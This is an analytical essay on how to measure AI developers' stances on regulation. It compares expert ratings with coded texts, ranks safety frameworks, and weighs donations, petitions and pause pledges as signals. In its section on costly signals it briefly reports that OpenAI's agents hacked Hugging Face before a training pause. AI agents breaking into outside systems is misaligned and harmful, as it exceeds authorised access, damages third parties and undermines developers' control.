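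The formula for turning sentences into a score also affects how well the methods agree. In the 1999 comparison, the correlation with experts was 0.78 when the balance of statements on Europe was divided by all mentions of Europe, and 0.59 when it was divided by the whole manifesto. In the 2010 comparison, dividing by the whole manifesto gave the higher correlation, 0.59 compared with 0.48. A formula that worked well on one set of documents may therefore not work as well on another.

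Marks and colleagues also looked at which parties the methods misplaced. They predicted each party's score on one measure from its scores on the other three and treated the difference between the predicted and actual scores as error. Errors were larger for parties on the far left or far right in both the expert and the manifesto data. Most of these parties oppose European integration, and opponents are spread more widely along the scale than supporters, who cluster near the top.

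Other sources of error each affected only one method. Experts did worse on parties that had changed their position between 1992 and 1999, and in countries where voters thought European integration less important. Manifestos did worse on internally divided parties. Marks and colleagues also describe small and new parties as difficult, but once they controlled for other characteristics, neither size nor newness had a statistically significant effect. The ten parties on which experts and manifestos disagreed most had a median vote share of about 9%, compared with 12% for the whole sample.

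Gessler and Hutter (2026), in *Measuring party positions and issue salience with mass media and manifesto data*, compared newspaper coverage with manifestos in 111 election campaigns in 15 European countries. Party positions in the two sources matched well on economic, cultural and European issues, but not on political issues such as democracy and corruption. This may be because hardly any party favours corruption, so coders have to find differences in how parties talk about a goal they share. Coders may have the same problem with AI safety, because every developer says it supports it.

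On salience, meaning how much attention parties gave Europe, Helbling and Tresch found that experts and manifestos agreed fairly well (0.62), but newspaper coverage was nearly unrelated to either (0.19 and −0.07). Parties may have changed their emphasis during the campaign, or newspapers may have chosen different subjects from the parties. Gessler and Hutter found that measures of salience differed most for niche parties and for less prominent issues outside economics. A count of news stories about a developer and regulation is therefore a poor guide to how much the developer cares about regulation.

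High agreement at one moment doesn't show that two methods can detect change. Suppose experts and coders both score five developers 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 in one year. A year later, the experts change only the first developer's score, raising it to 2, while the coders change only the last one's, lowering it to 8. The new scores still correlate at 0.98, yet the experts and coders disagree about which developer moved. Anyone who wants to know whether developers have become less supportive of regulation would have to compare changes in the scores, which are usually much smaller than the differences between developers and therefore harder to measure.

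### Which method researchers blamed

When two methods disagree, the correlation doesn't show which is wrong. Marks and colleagues went back to the manifestos of three parties with particularly large gaps between the methods' estimates.

The clearest case was the Vlaams Blok, a Flemish nationalist party. Its 1995 manifesto rejected the Maastricht Treaty and European citizenship, and eight of nine experts placed the party on the sceptical side of the scale. Marks and colleagues counted 1,037 words of criticism of European integration and 604 of praise. Yet the Manifesto Project's coders recorded no negative statements about integration for the Vlaams Blok or any other of the ten Belgian parties in the sample, so the fault probably lay in how they applied the codebook.

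Ireland's Progressive Democrats had the opposite problem. Experts placed the party at 6 or 7 out of 7, but coders found slightly more criticism of Europe than support in its manifesto. The party had campaigned for a yes vote in Ireland's European referendums, but in the manifesto it asked for better terms on fishing and farm exports and was cautious about joining the single currency. A developer could easily look just as hostile if it supported a testing bill but spent most of its letter asking for amendments.

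The right answer is less obvious for the third party, Germany's post-communist PDS. Moderates drafted its 1998 manifesto, with concessions to hardliners, and coders found it largely favourable to Europe. Experts gave the party an average of 3.2 out of 7. When surveyed, its members of parliament were favourable to the common currency but among the most sceptical about unifying Western Europe. Part of the disagreement came from putting different questions under one heading.

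Marks and colleagues concluded that the expert survey was the most accurate of the four sources, though combining all four was more accurate still. This conclusion calls for caution because two of the researchers, Marks and Steenbergen, had run the expert survey, and because three of the four sources were surveys of people's judgements. What the sources had in common was therefore likely to resemble a survey more than a text. In that analysis, the expert survey had a loading of 0.99 on the common factor and manifestos 0.82. When Helbling and Tresch used two surveys and two kinds of text, manifestos did marginally better than expert surveys in both samples. Which measure seems most valid thus depends partly on which others researchers include.

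Still, the case studies are good evidence against the manifesto codes for particular parties, because anyone can check them against the manifestos. The best lesson for research on AI developers is probably that, after calculating a correlation, researchers should find out why the organisations with the largest gaps between methods have them.

### What may not carry over to AI developers

The most obvious difference is the number of organisations. With 65 parties, a correlation of 0.78 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.66 to 0.86. The same correlation among seven developers would have an interval of about 0.07 to 0.97, from almost no agreement to nearly perfect agreement.

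Developers' positions may also differ less than parties' do. European parties range from those that want to dismantle the European Union to those that want a federal state, and a wide range makes a high correlation easier to reach. Suppose two methods each have an error variance of 1. If the real differences between organisations have a variance of 9, the methods correlate at 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9. If the real differences have a variance of only 1, the correlation falls to 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5, although neither method has become less precise. A weak correlation among five companies that all profess concern about safety wouldn't necessarily mean the methods are bad.

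Mistakes that experts share could also matter more for AI developers, because the same few dozen people would probably score all of them. In the party surveys, a false impression common among Belgian academics did not affect the scores of Greek parties, because other specialists judged those.

Developers also share several of the traits that made parties hard to place. Most have taken positions on AI law for only a few years, and some have changed them within months. Some write very little about a given bill. (The median manifesto in the 1999 comparison had 23 statements on Europe, and a fifth had three or fewer.) But researchers can collect a developer's letters and expert placements for the same month, which would remove the ten-year gaps that complicated the party comparison.

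This suggests that the methods would agree less about developers' positions than about established parties' positions on the left–right scale, but that is a guess until somebody measures it.

### Two rankings of five companies

The closest available comparison is between the scores that Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI gave to safety frameworks and the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. Neither measures only developers' positions, so the calculation illustrates how to compare two methods but does not validate either.

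SaferAI's assessment closed before February 2026 and included a framework that xAI released in August 2025, so the nearest edition of the Index is Winter 2025, from December. Five companies appear in both. The Index ranked Anthropic first, followed by OpenAI with a C+, Google DeepMind with a C, xAI in fourth place overall and Meta in sixth.

| Company | SaferAI score | SaferAI rank | Index rank | Difference | Squared |
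|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta | 21% | 3 | 5 | −2 | 4 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| xAI | 16% | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Spearman's correlation measures how closely two rankings match, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. With no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a company's two ranks and n is the number of companies. The squared differences add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.70.

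With only five companies, a correlation of 0.70 is not statistically significant, though it looks like fairly strong agreement. Five companies can be ranked in 120 orders. Fourteen of these match SaferAI's order at least this well, and another fourteen are at least as close to its exact reverse. If the order were random, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would therefore have a probability of 28/120, or 23%. For a correlation of 0.90, the probability would be 10/120, or 8%. Only a perfect match or a perfect reversal, at 2/120, would meet the usual 5% threshold. With about nine companies, a correlation of 0.70 would meet it.

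The result is also fragile. Meta is only about one point ahead of Google DeepMind in SaferAI's scores, and if they changed places, the correlation would rise from 0.70 to 0.90. Using the Summer 2026 edition, in which Meta overtook xAI, also raises it to 0.90. That edition gives the better match even though it is less appropriate for the comparison and several companies had revised their frameworks after SaferAI scored them.

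As with the parties, the largest gap is the most informative. Stelling and colleagues note that they ranked Meta above Google DeepMind, while other assessments did the reverse. AI Lab Watch, for example, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. They explain that Meta's framework has more explicit commitments on modelling risks and monitoring models after release, while Google DeepMind's relies on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Other assessments also cover safety research and the documents that accompany new models.

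This explanation is convincing for Meta, because readers can check it against the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues add that the assessments complement each other by measuring different things. That may be true, but if researchers treat agreement as confirmation and disagreement as evidence of different concepts, no result can count against their measurements. They need to say beforehand which scores should agree. For example, SaferAI's scores should match the Index's grades for Safety Frameworks more closely than its overall grades, and it would be concerning if they didn't.

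### How shared evidence produces agreement

SaferAI's scorers and the Index's reviewers both judge the companies' safety frameworks, so their sources overlap. If a company promises tests in its framework but never runs them, both groups may give it credit, and their agreement will reflect the wording of the promise.

One rating can also be an input to another. The Summer 2025 edition of the Index took its assessment of safety frameworks from SaferAI, so a correlation between SaferAI's ratings and that edition would partly compare SaferAI's ratings with its own work. If one of six equally weighted domains were an exact copy of an outside rating, and all six varied equally and independently, the copying alone would produce a correlation of 1/√6, or about 0.41, between the overall score and the outside rating.

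It is unclear whether the panels for the two later editions also received SaferAI's ratings. The Institute's public summary of the Summer 2026 edition doesn't mention SaferAI, but it lists model cards, research papers and benchmark results only as examples of the evidence, so that panel may still have seen the ratings. The Institute could clear this up by publishing a list of every outside rating that reviewers saw. The Index may also have influenced Stelling and colleagues, who knew its ranking by the time they wrote up their results.

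Including companies that have no safety framework can make the agreement look more convincing still. The Summer 2026 Index ranks nine companies, of which four (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral) had no framework for SaferAI to score. Counting them as zero ties them for last on SaferAI's scale and gives a correlation of 0.85 between the two rankings. That is slightly below the 0.90 for the five companies with frameworks, but with nine companies it easily passes the 5% significance test. Yet the four additions provide little new evidence that either method can judge a framework, because they mostly show that both give low scores to companies that disclose little.

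The party studies have a milder version of this problem, because experts on a party have often read its manifesto. But the studies also drew on voters, few of whom read manifestos, and on members of parliament, who knew their parties from the inside. No comparable sources exist yet for AI developers.

### A better test

A convincing test would keep the evidence behind each measurement as separate as possible, then check which one predicts what companies do next. The researchers would first choose one dimension, such as support for laws that require safety testing, and publish their plan before collecting any scores. They should also include as many developers as they can. SaferAI's paper lists twenty companies that had published a framework, promised one or done neither. With twenty companies, a correlation of about 0.45 would be significant at the 5% level.

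One group of experts would place each developer without receiving a dossier. They would still remember news stories and company documents, so the researchers should ask what each placement relied on and exclude anyone who had worked on the Index or on SaferAI's scores. A second group, chosen at random from the same pool, could receive a dossier first. Any difference between the two groups' scores would help show how much a prepared summary changes experts' judgements. This would also help readers interpret the Index, whose reviewers all see such a summary.

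Coders would read the developers' letters and consultation replies with the names of companies, products and executives removed. They would still recognize some companies by their distinctive vocabulary, so the researchers could ask them to guess who wrote each text after coding it. If coders who recognized Anthropic's texts scored them higher than coders who didn't, the company's reputation probably affected the coding.

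Developers' own policy staff could provide a third measurement, as members of parliament did for parties. They would need anonymity, and even then might describe their company as they would like it to be.

The researchers would then finalize all the scores and wait for a new set of bills. People who hadn't seen the scores would record what each developer did: whether it registered support or opposition, which amendments it requested and what it paid lobbyists to work on. The scoring has to come first because an expert who already knew that a company had fought a bill could base the company's score on that knowledge, and the score would then not be a real prediction.

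Researchers should also compare both sets of scores with a simple rule, such as assuming that each company will do what it did on the last similar bill. If neither the experts' scores nor the coders' scores predict lobbying better than that rule, they add little to a forecast.

Even with this design, the sample would be small. Perhaps only eight of the twenty developers would take a visible position on any given bill. Following those eight through five bills would give forty observations, but these would not be independent, since each company, including any with unusual habits, would be counted five times. The researchers would probably need several years of bills to say with much confidence whether experts or coders were better.

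## When a company's parts, statements and conduct differ

Anyone who measures "OpenAI's position" has to decide who counts as OpenAI. In 2026, people at different levels of the company took actions that suggest different positions on AI regulation. The examples below come from Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Stan's *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (2026) and a list of petition signatories that GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied in *Pacing the Frontier*.

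| Part of OpenAI | What it did |
|---|---|
| The company | Endorsed SB 315, the Illinois bill on independent audits |
| Sam Altman, chief executive | Said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development with White House officials |
| Greg Brockman, president | Gave $25 million with his wife in 2025 to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes restrictive AI rules, then told staff in June 2026 that they had no plans to give more |
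| 330 employees | Signed a petition for tools to slow AI development |
| A smaller group of employees | Said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival fund, the Guardrails Alliance |

An expert rating OpenAI's support for binding rules could justify a high score by citing the company's endorsement or a low one by citing its president's donation.

### Choosing the unit

The right unit of analysis depends on the question. A policy team's requests are probably the best guide to what a company will lobby for next, while dissent among researchers may show where pressure for change will come from. For a company's position on a law, the sensible default is what it submits or announces in its own name. Executives' personal acts, employees' petitions and trade associations' letters belong in separate rows.

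OpenAI asks for a similar rule in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), which states that the company has not donated to any super PAC (an American political fund that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), that Brockman's gift was personal, and that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI". But Brockman also signed President Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement on OpenAI's behalf while Leading the Future was spending millions on at least 48 congressional races, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026).

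Researchers shouldn't simply accept a company's own account of what counts as part of it. OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, advised on setting up Leading the Future, though the company says he is no longer involved. Nathan Leamer, who runs an affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, told Transformer that OpenAI was one of his four funders and that "the corporate funders all have a say". OpenAI and Leading the Future both deny that the company has provided any money. Leamer may have used "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman. The nonprofit doesn't have to name its donors, so public records can't show whether OpenAI is one of them, and a coder should mark the link as disputed.

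Leading the Future and Build American AI became friendlier to state safety laws at about the same time as OpenAI. This is weak evidence that OpenAI influenced them, because Build American AI endorsed SB 315 only after the legislature had passed it, when opposing it could achieve little.

### What the employees' petition measures

On 28 July 2026, employees of several developers published "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing AI development. The petition doesn't ask any company to slow down now, as Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. A coder who relied on headlines such as CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) could easily miss this.

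The copied list of the petition's signatories from the first day has 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Semafor later gave a total of 1,224. These counts can't be used to rank the companies by how worried their staff are, because the companies differ in size and nobody has published how many employees saw the petition and chose not to sign.

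The petition isn't independent of the employers either. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it. According to Semafor, both companies backed it. The petition is therefore partly a statement by these two companies, and treating each company's endorsement and its employees' signatures as separate confirmation of the same view would be double counting.

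Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the petition, but Semafor reports that the company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, disagreed with the call for pacing. He argued that "superintelligence" shouldn't be restricted to a few institutions. A researcher who inferred Meta's position from its employees' signatures would probably count the company as a supporter of the petition by mistake.

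A company can also sign two documents that look inconsistent on a single scale. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that OpenAI signed a letter supporting open-weight models four days before the petition appeared. The chip maker Nvidia organised the letter. Someone can support both open models and better tools for slowing development, but a coder using a single scale from "accelerate" to "restrain" would record a sharp change of position within a week.

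### Company money and executives' money

Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that advocates AI safeguards, in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. In its first announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it wanted the money to support policies including transparency rules, export controls on chips, and opposition to federal override of state laws unless Congress enacted stronger safeguards. The donation is therefore evidence about Anthropic's position on binding rules and on national versus state law, two of the dimensions that matter for developers.

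It is less clear how closely the money is connected to elections. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) presented the first gift as support for candidates. In July, Anthropic (2026) said that neither gift could be used to influence a candidate's election, a restriction it had not mentioned in February.

Public First Action has nevertheless passed nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, which backs Democrats (Axios, *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, 2026). This doesn't show that anyone broke the restriction, because other donors' money could easily cover the transfer. By the end of June, Public First Action said it had raised $80 million, only $20 million of it from Anthropic (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). However, if Anthropic pays for public education,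 the group can spend more of its other donations on candidates.

In May, Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First super PAC, which may spend it for or against candidates, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). A researcher who attributes Brockman's gift to OpenAI has to attribute Amodei's to Anthropic. Meta's case is easier to attribute because the company itself put "tens of millions" of dollars into a super PAC that opposes AI regulation, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and other AI giants stand on regulation*.

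### Cheap talk and costly signals

Companies also choose their words to serve their own interests. In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026), experts told the Associated Press that warnings about dangerous AI may help both companies gain political influence and attract investors before they go public. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, argued that such warnings distract from present harms such as military use. Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for several years. A coming share sale is therefore unlikely to explain the earlier calls, though other commercial motives might.

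In economics, cheap talk is a statement that costs nothing to make and doesn't bind the speaker. It can be true, and Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that it can convey information when speaker and listener want similar outcomes, but conveys less as their interests diverge. A costly signal can be more convincing if it is harder to send for someone who is only pretending. In Michael Spence's 1973 example, employers can use a degree to judge workers' ability even if it teaches nothing useful, because less able workers find it harder to earn.

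What a company says or does is stronger evidence of support for a policy when real supporters are much more likely than opponents to say or do it. Suppose, as an invented example, that a researcher initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a company supports a testing law. If 90% of supporters and 75% of opponents would praise "thoughtful regulation" in an interview, hearing that praise raises the probability only to 0.90/(0.90 + 0.75), or 55%. If 30% of supporters and 3% of opponents would endorse a named bill before the vote, an endorsement raises the probability from 50% to 0.30/(0.30 + 0.03), or 91%.

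Silence is much weaker evidence of a company's position. With the same figures, a company that doesn't endorse the bill still has a 42% chance of being a supporter (0.70 / [0.70 + 0.97]), because most supporters don't endorse bills either.

The available evidence can be ranked roughly by cost, from the cheapest to the most expensive:

| Evidence | What it costs the company | Example | Main difficulty |
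|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | Almost nothing | Altman's podcast remark that "we may have to pace" AI development | It names no rule or date |
| Consultation reply | Staff time and a public record | OpenAI's 2025 request for a voluntary framework that overrides state laws | The company writes for a particular government |
| Endorsement of a named bill | New duties if it passes, and friction with allies | OpenAI's support for SB 315 | Support is cheap once a bill is sure to pass |
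| Donation | Money and criticism | Anthropic's $40 million | The recipient may pursue several aims |
| Delayed release or paused training | Revenue and time | OpenAI's training pause in August 2026 | The company may have had no choice |

A consultation reply takes little effort, but it can still be informative because the government might do what the company asks. Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI, which had loudly called for AI legislation a year or two earlier, asked the White House for a narrow voluntary framework instead. A company that secretly wanted strict legislation would be taking a risk by making that request.

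A company's endorsements need to be read together. Before it backed SB 315, OpenAI supported another Illinois bill, which would have shielded AI companies from liability. It dropped that support after employees objected. Recording only its endorsement of SB 315 would make the company look more consistent than it was.

The size of a donation matters less than what it costs the donor. Forty million dollars is a large sum in a policy campaign, but Reuters reports that Anthropic is preparing for a public offering that is expected to be among the largest ever and that analysts and investors may regard as a far bigger prize. The donation is better evidence than an interview, but it doesn't show that Anthropic would accept a rule that seriously hurt its business.

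Delays are the most expensive signal on the list, but they are easy to misread. Nolan reports that American officials forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6, and that export controls led to the suspension of two Anthropic models for several weeks. Because government action caused these delays, they are not evidence of whether either company would pause voluntarily. Anthropic's decision to give Claude Mythos Preview only to selected cyber defenders is better evidence, because the company describes it as its own choice.

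OpenAI's pause in August also looks voluntary, but it came after the company's agents had hacked Hugging Face, so it may partly have been damage control. Anthropic responded that its own safeguards prevent the behaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). If that is true, the fact that Anthropic hasn't paused doesn't show that it is less willing to. A voluntary pause also doesn't show that a company supports binding rules, since the company might be trying to persuade legislators that they don't need to act.

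### Whether companies are more hostile in private

Critics of the industry often claim that developers oppose regulation more in private than in public. Some offer this only as an impression, which is hard to check.

*OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) provides the best evidence. It draws on documents that TIME obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. They show that OpenAI lobbied to weaken significant parts of the EU AI Act, in ways that would reduce its own burden, while Altman was touring world capitals and calling for global regulation. The evidence is a record of the company's dealings with officials, so readers don't have to trust an unnamed source. The documents show that OpenAI's public message was incomplete, but they don't show that it secretly wanted no law, because a company can support regulation in general and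 sincerely object to particular provisions.

Other evidence often supports a different claim. A commentary in Tech Policy Press cites an investigation by two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which concluded that OpenAI and four other companies had helped weaken the EU's Code of Practice. It also cites OpenAI's opposition to a California bill and Altman's threat to leave the EU, though he made that threat publicly. Charlie Blaettler of the Guardrails Alliance told Reuters that some industry leaders "pay lip service to regulation" while funding its opponents. That spending conflicts with their statements, but it appears in public filings.

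Journalists prefer conflict and have little reason to publish a letter that repeats a company's speeches, so the private evidence can look stronger than it is. A few striking documents can show that private opposition happens, but not how often.

Company leaders can also favour regulation or restraint in private conversations. Altman, for example, has said publicly that he told White House officials AI development needs pacing, though nothing else supports his account.

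For a fairer test, a researcher could request every developer's correspondence with officials about one law. Coders would score those letters and the companies' public statements with the same codebook, without knowing which texts were private. The researcher would then compare each company's average score for its letters with its average for its public statements. This would cover only written contacts that officials agree to release, but it would still be much better than comparing a company's most flattering speech with its most embarrassing letter.

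### Voluntary commitments to the White House

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* compares promises with documented conduct. Sixteen companies signed eight commitments between July 2023 and July 2024, on subjects such as testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights. The researchers divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two of them independently scored every company on every indicator, using material the companies had published by the end of 2024.

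A score of 1 means that this material shows the company met the indicator. A score of 0 can mean either that the evidence was insufficient or that the search found nothing. The average across the companies was 53.3%:

| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% |
| Google | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 73.3% |
| Amazon | 66.7% |
| Meta | 66.7% |
| Apple (lowest) | 13.3% |

Each indicator is worth 3.3 points, so OpenAI leads Anthropic by only one indicator. Apple signed a year after the first group, only five months before the cut-off.

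Giving companies a zero when they disclose nothing gives them a reason to disclose what they do, but it makes the scores a poor estimate of conduct. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish the relevant information, so a company could have kept the others perfectly and still scored zero on them.

This matters most for the security of model weights, where eleven companies scored zero, because publishing security arrangements can help attackers. The study gives the average score for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The lower figure is the credible one, because the other five companies each met at most two of the three indicators, so the average can't exceed 10/48, or 20.8%.

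Unlike missing evidence, missing products counted in a company's favor. Companies that made no audio or image models received full marks on the commitment to watermark such output, because it didn't apply to them. The researchers also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct undermined those steps. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

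The two scorers agreed on 75.6% of their initial judgements. The study describes this as substantial agreement, but with two possible scores, that rate can't give a Krippendorff's alpha above about 0.51, and the usual minimum is 0.667. The whole team then discussed the disagreements and published a reason for every final score. The gap between OpenAI and Apple is far too large for disputed judgements to explain, but gaps of one or two indicators mean little.

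### Anthropic's revised pause pledge

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its original promise to pause when its safeguards fell behind its models with one that depended partly on its lead over competitors. A coder who compares the old and new texts will record less willingness to pause alone, whatever the company's reasons. (The coder should also look at earlier versions, since a silent revision had already weakened the promise in 2024.)

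An expert's rating may not reflect a change in a company's policy. Anthropic has a reputation for caution, and an expert who last read its policy in 2024 could still place it near the top of the scale. Suppose the policy's coded score falls from 8 to 4 while the experts' average rating falls only from 8 to 7. The experts may be relying on an outdated reputation, or they may be giving Anthropic credit for conduct that the policy doesn't cover. Showing the new policy to a random half of the experts would help distinguish these explanations.

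Critics call the revision a retreat. Axios reports that the AI Safety Index's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause, and called this "moving the goalposts". A promise that depends on having a lead protects least in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in deciding that its lead is too small for the promise to apply.

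The revision can also be read as a response to competition, since a pause by one company might only let a less careful rival take the lead. The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" accept much of this premise, acknowledging that no developer can realistically slow down alone. In July, Anthropic called for governments to have a way to slow or block models that pose a serious risk of catastrophic harm. On this reading, the company gave up a promise it considered ineffective and asked for a rule that would bind every developer.

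These readings disagree more about Anthropic's motives than about its commitment. "Retreat" accurately describes the change in its willingness to pause on its own, because the company promises less than it did. Its willingness to pause along with competitors needs its own score. The $40 million for Public First Action is modest evidence that Anthropic takes collective rules seriously. Support for an enforceable law that delayed one of its own models while a rival was close behind would be stronger evidence. If the company lobbied against such a law, the adaptation argument would look much more like an excuse.

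### How InfluenceMap scores climate lobbying

Climate policy researchers have dealt with similar mixtures of evidence for years. InfluenceMap, a think tank based in London, scores how far companies support or obstruct climate policy. Its analysts use a grid of policy questions and kinds of evidence, including company websites, executives' statements, consultation replies, financial disclosures and press reports. They score the evidence on a five-point scale from −2 to +2 and combine the weighted results into an organisation score from 0 to 100. A separate measure of how actively the company engages with policy distinguishes an intense opponent from a company that opposes a policy once.

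InfluenceMap scores trade associations separately, then gives each company a relationship score based on its associations' positions and how close its ties to them are. A letter grade combines this score with the company's own, but readers can see both. Applied to AI developers, this method would partly solve the problem of how to score Google and Meta on SB 315, a bill opposed by a trade association to which both belong. The association's opposition would lower their relationship scores but would not be recorded as a statement by either company.

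InfluenceMap also leaves a cell unscored if it finds no relevant evidence. Suppose a researcher asks ten questions about a developer and finds evidence on four, three of them favourable. Counting the missing answers as zero gives 30%, and leaving them out gives 75%. The first figure treats a lack of evidence as failure, and the second relies on only four answers, so the researcher should report how many questions had evidence along with the score.

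The combined score can still hide a conflict between, say, a chief executive's speeches and the company's consultation replies, so readers have to look at the separate cells.

Climate analysts also have a clearer benchmark, because they can compare policies with scientific assessments of the emission cuts needed to limit warming. There is no equivalent agreement about AI. Mistral told Axios that open, independently scrutinised models are a check on concentrated power, while other developers want restrictions on some open models. Analysts scoring "support for safety" would have to take a side in that dispute, but they could score "support for restrictions on open models" without doing so.

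### What a measurement has to state

Each score or entry should specify whose position it describes, when they took it, whom they were addressing and what kind of evidence supports it. Four entries from the cases above would look like this:

| Unit | Date | Audience | Evidence | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2025 | White House | Consultation reply | Asked for a voluntary framework that overrides state laws |
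| Greg Brockman | 2025 | Voters, through Leading the Future | Personal donation | Gave $25 million with his wife |
| OpenAI | Mid-2026 | Illinois legislators | Endorsement of a named bill | Supported independent audits |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | The public | Safety framework | Made a pause depend partly on its lead |

The two OpenAI entries may differ because the company changed its mind, or because it asks for different things from Washington and from a state. Transformer reports that OpenAI suggested SB 315 and the California and New York laws as models for federal legislation, which makes a change of mind more likely. A formal request to Congress for the same audit requirement would be stronger evidence, because OpenAI would then be taking its 2026 position at the federal level too.
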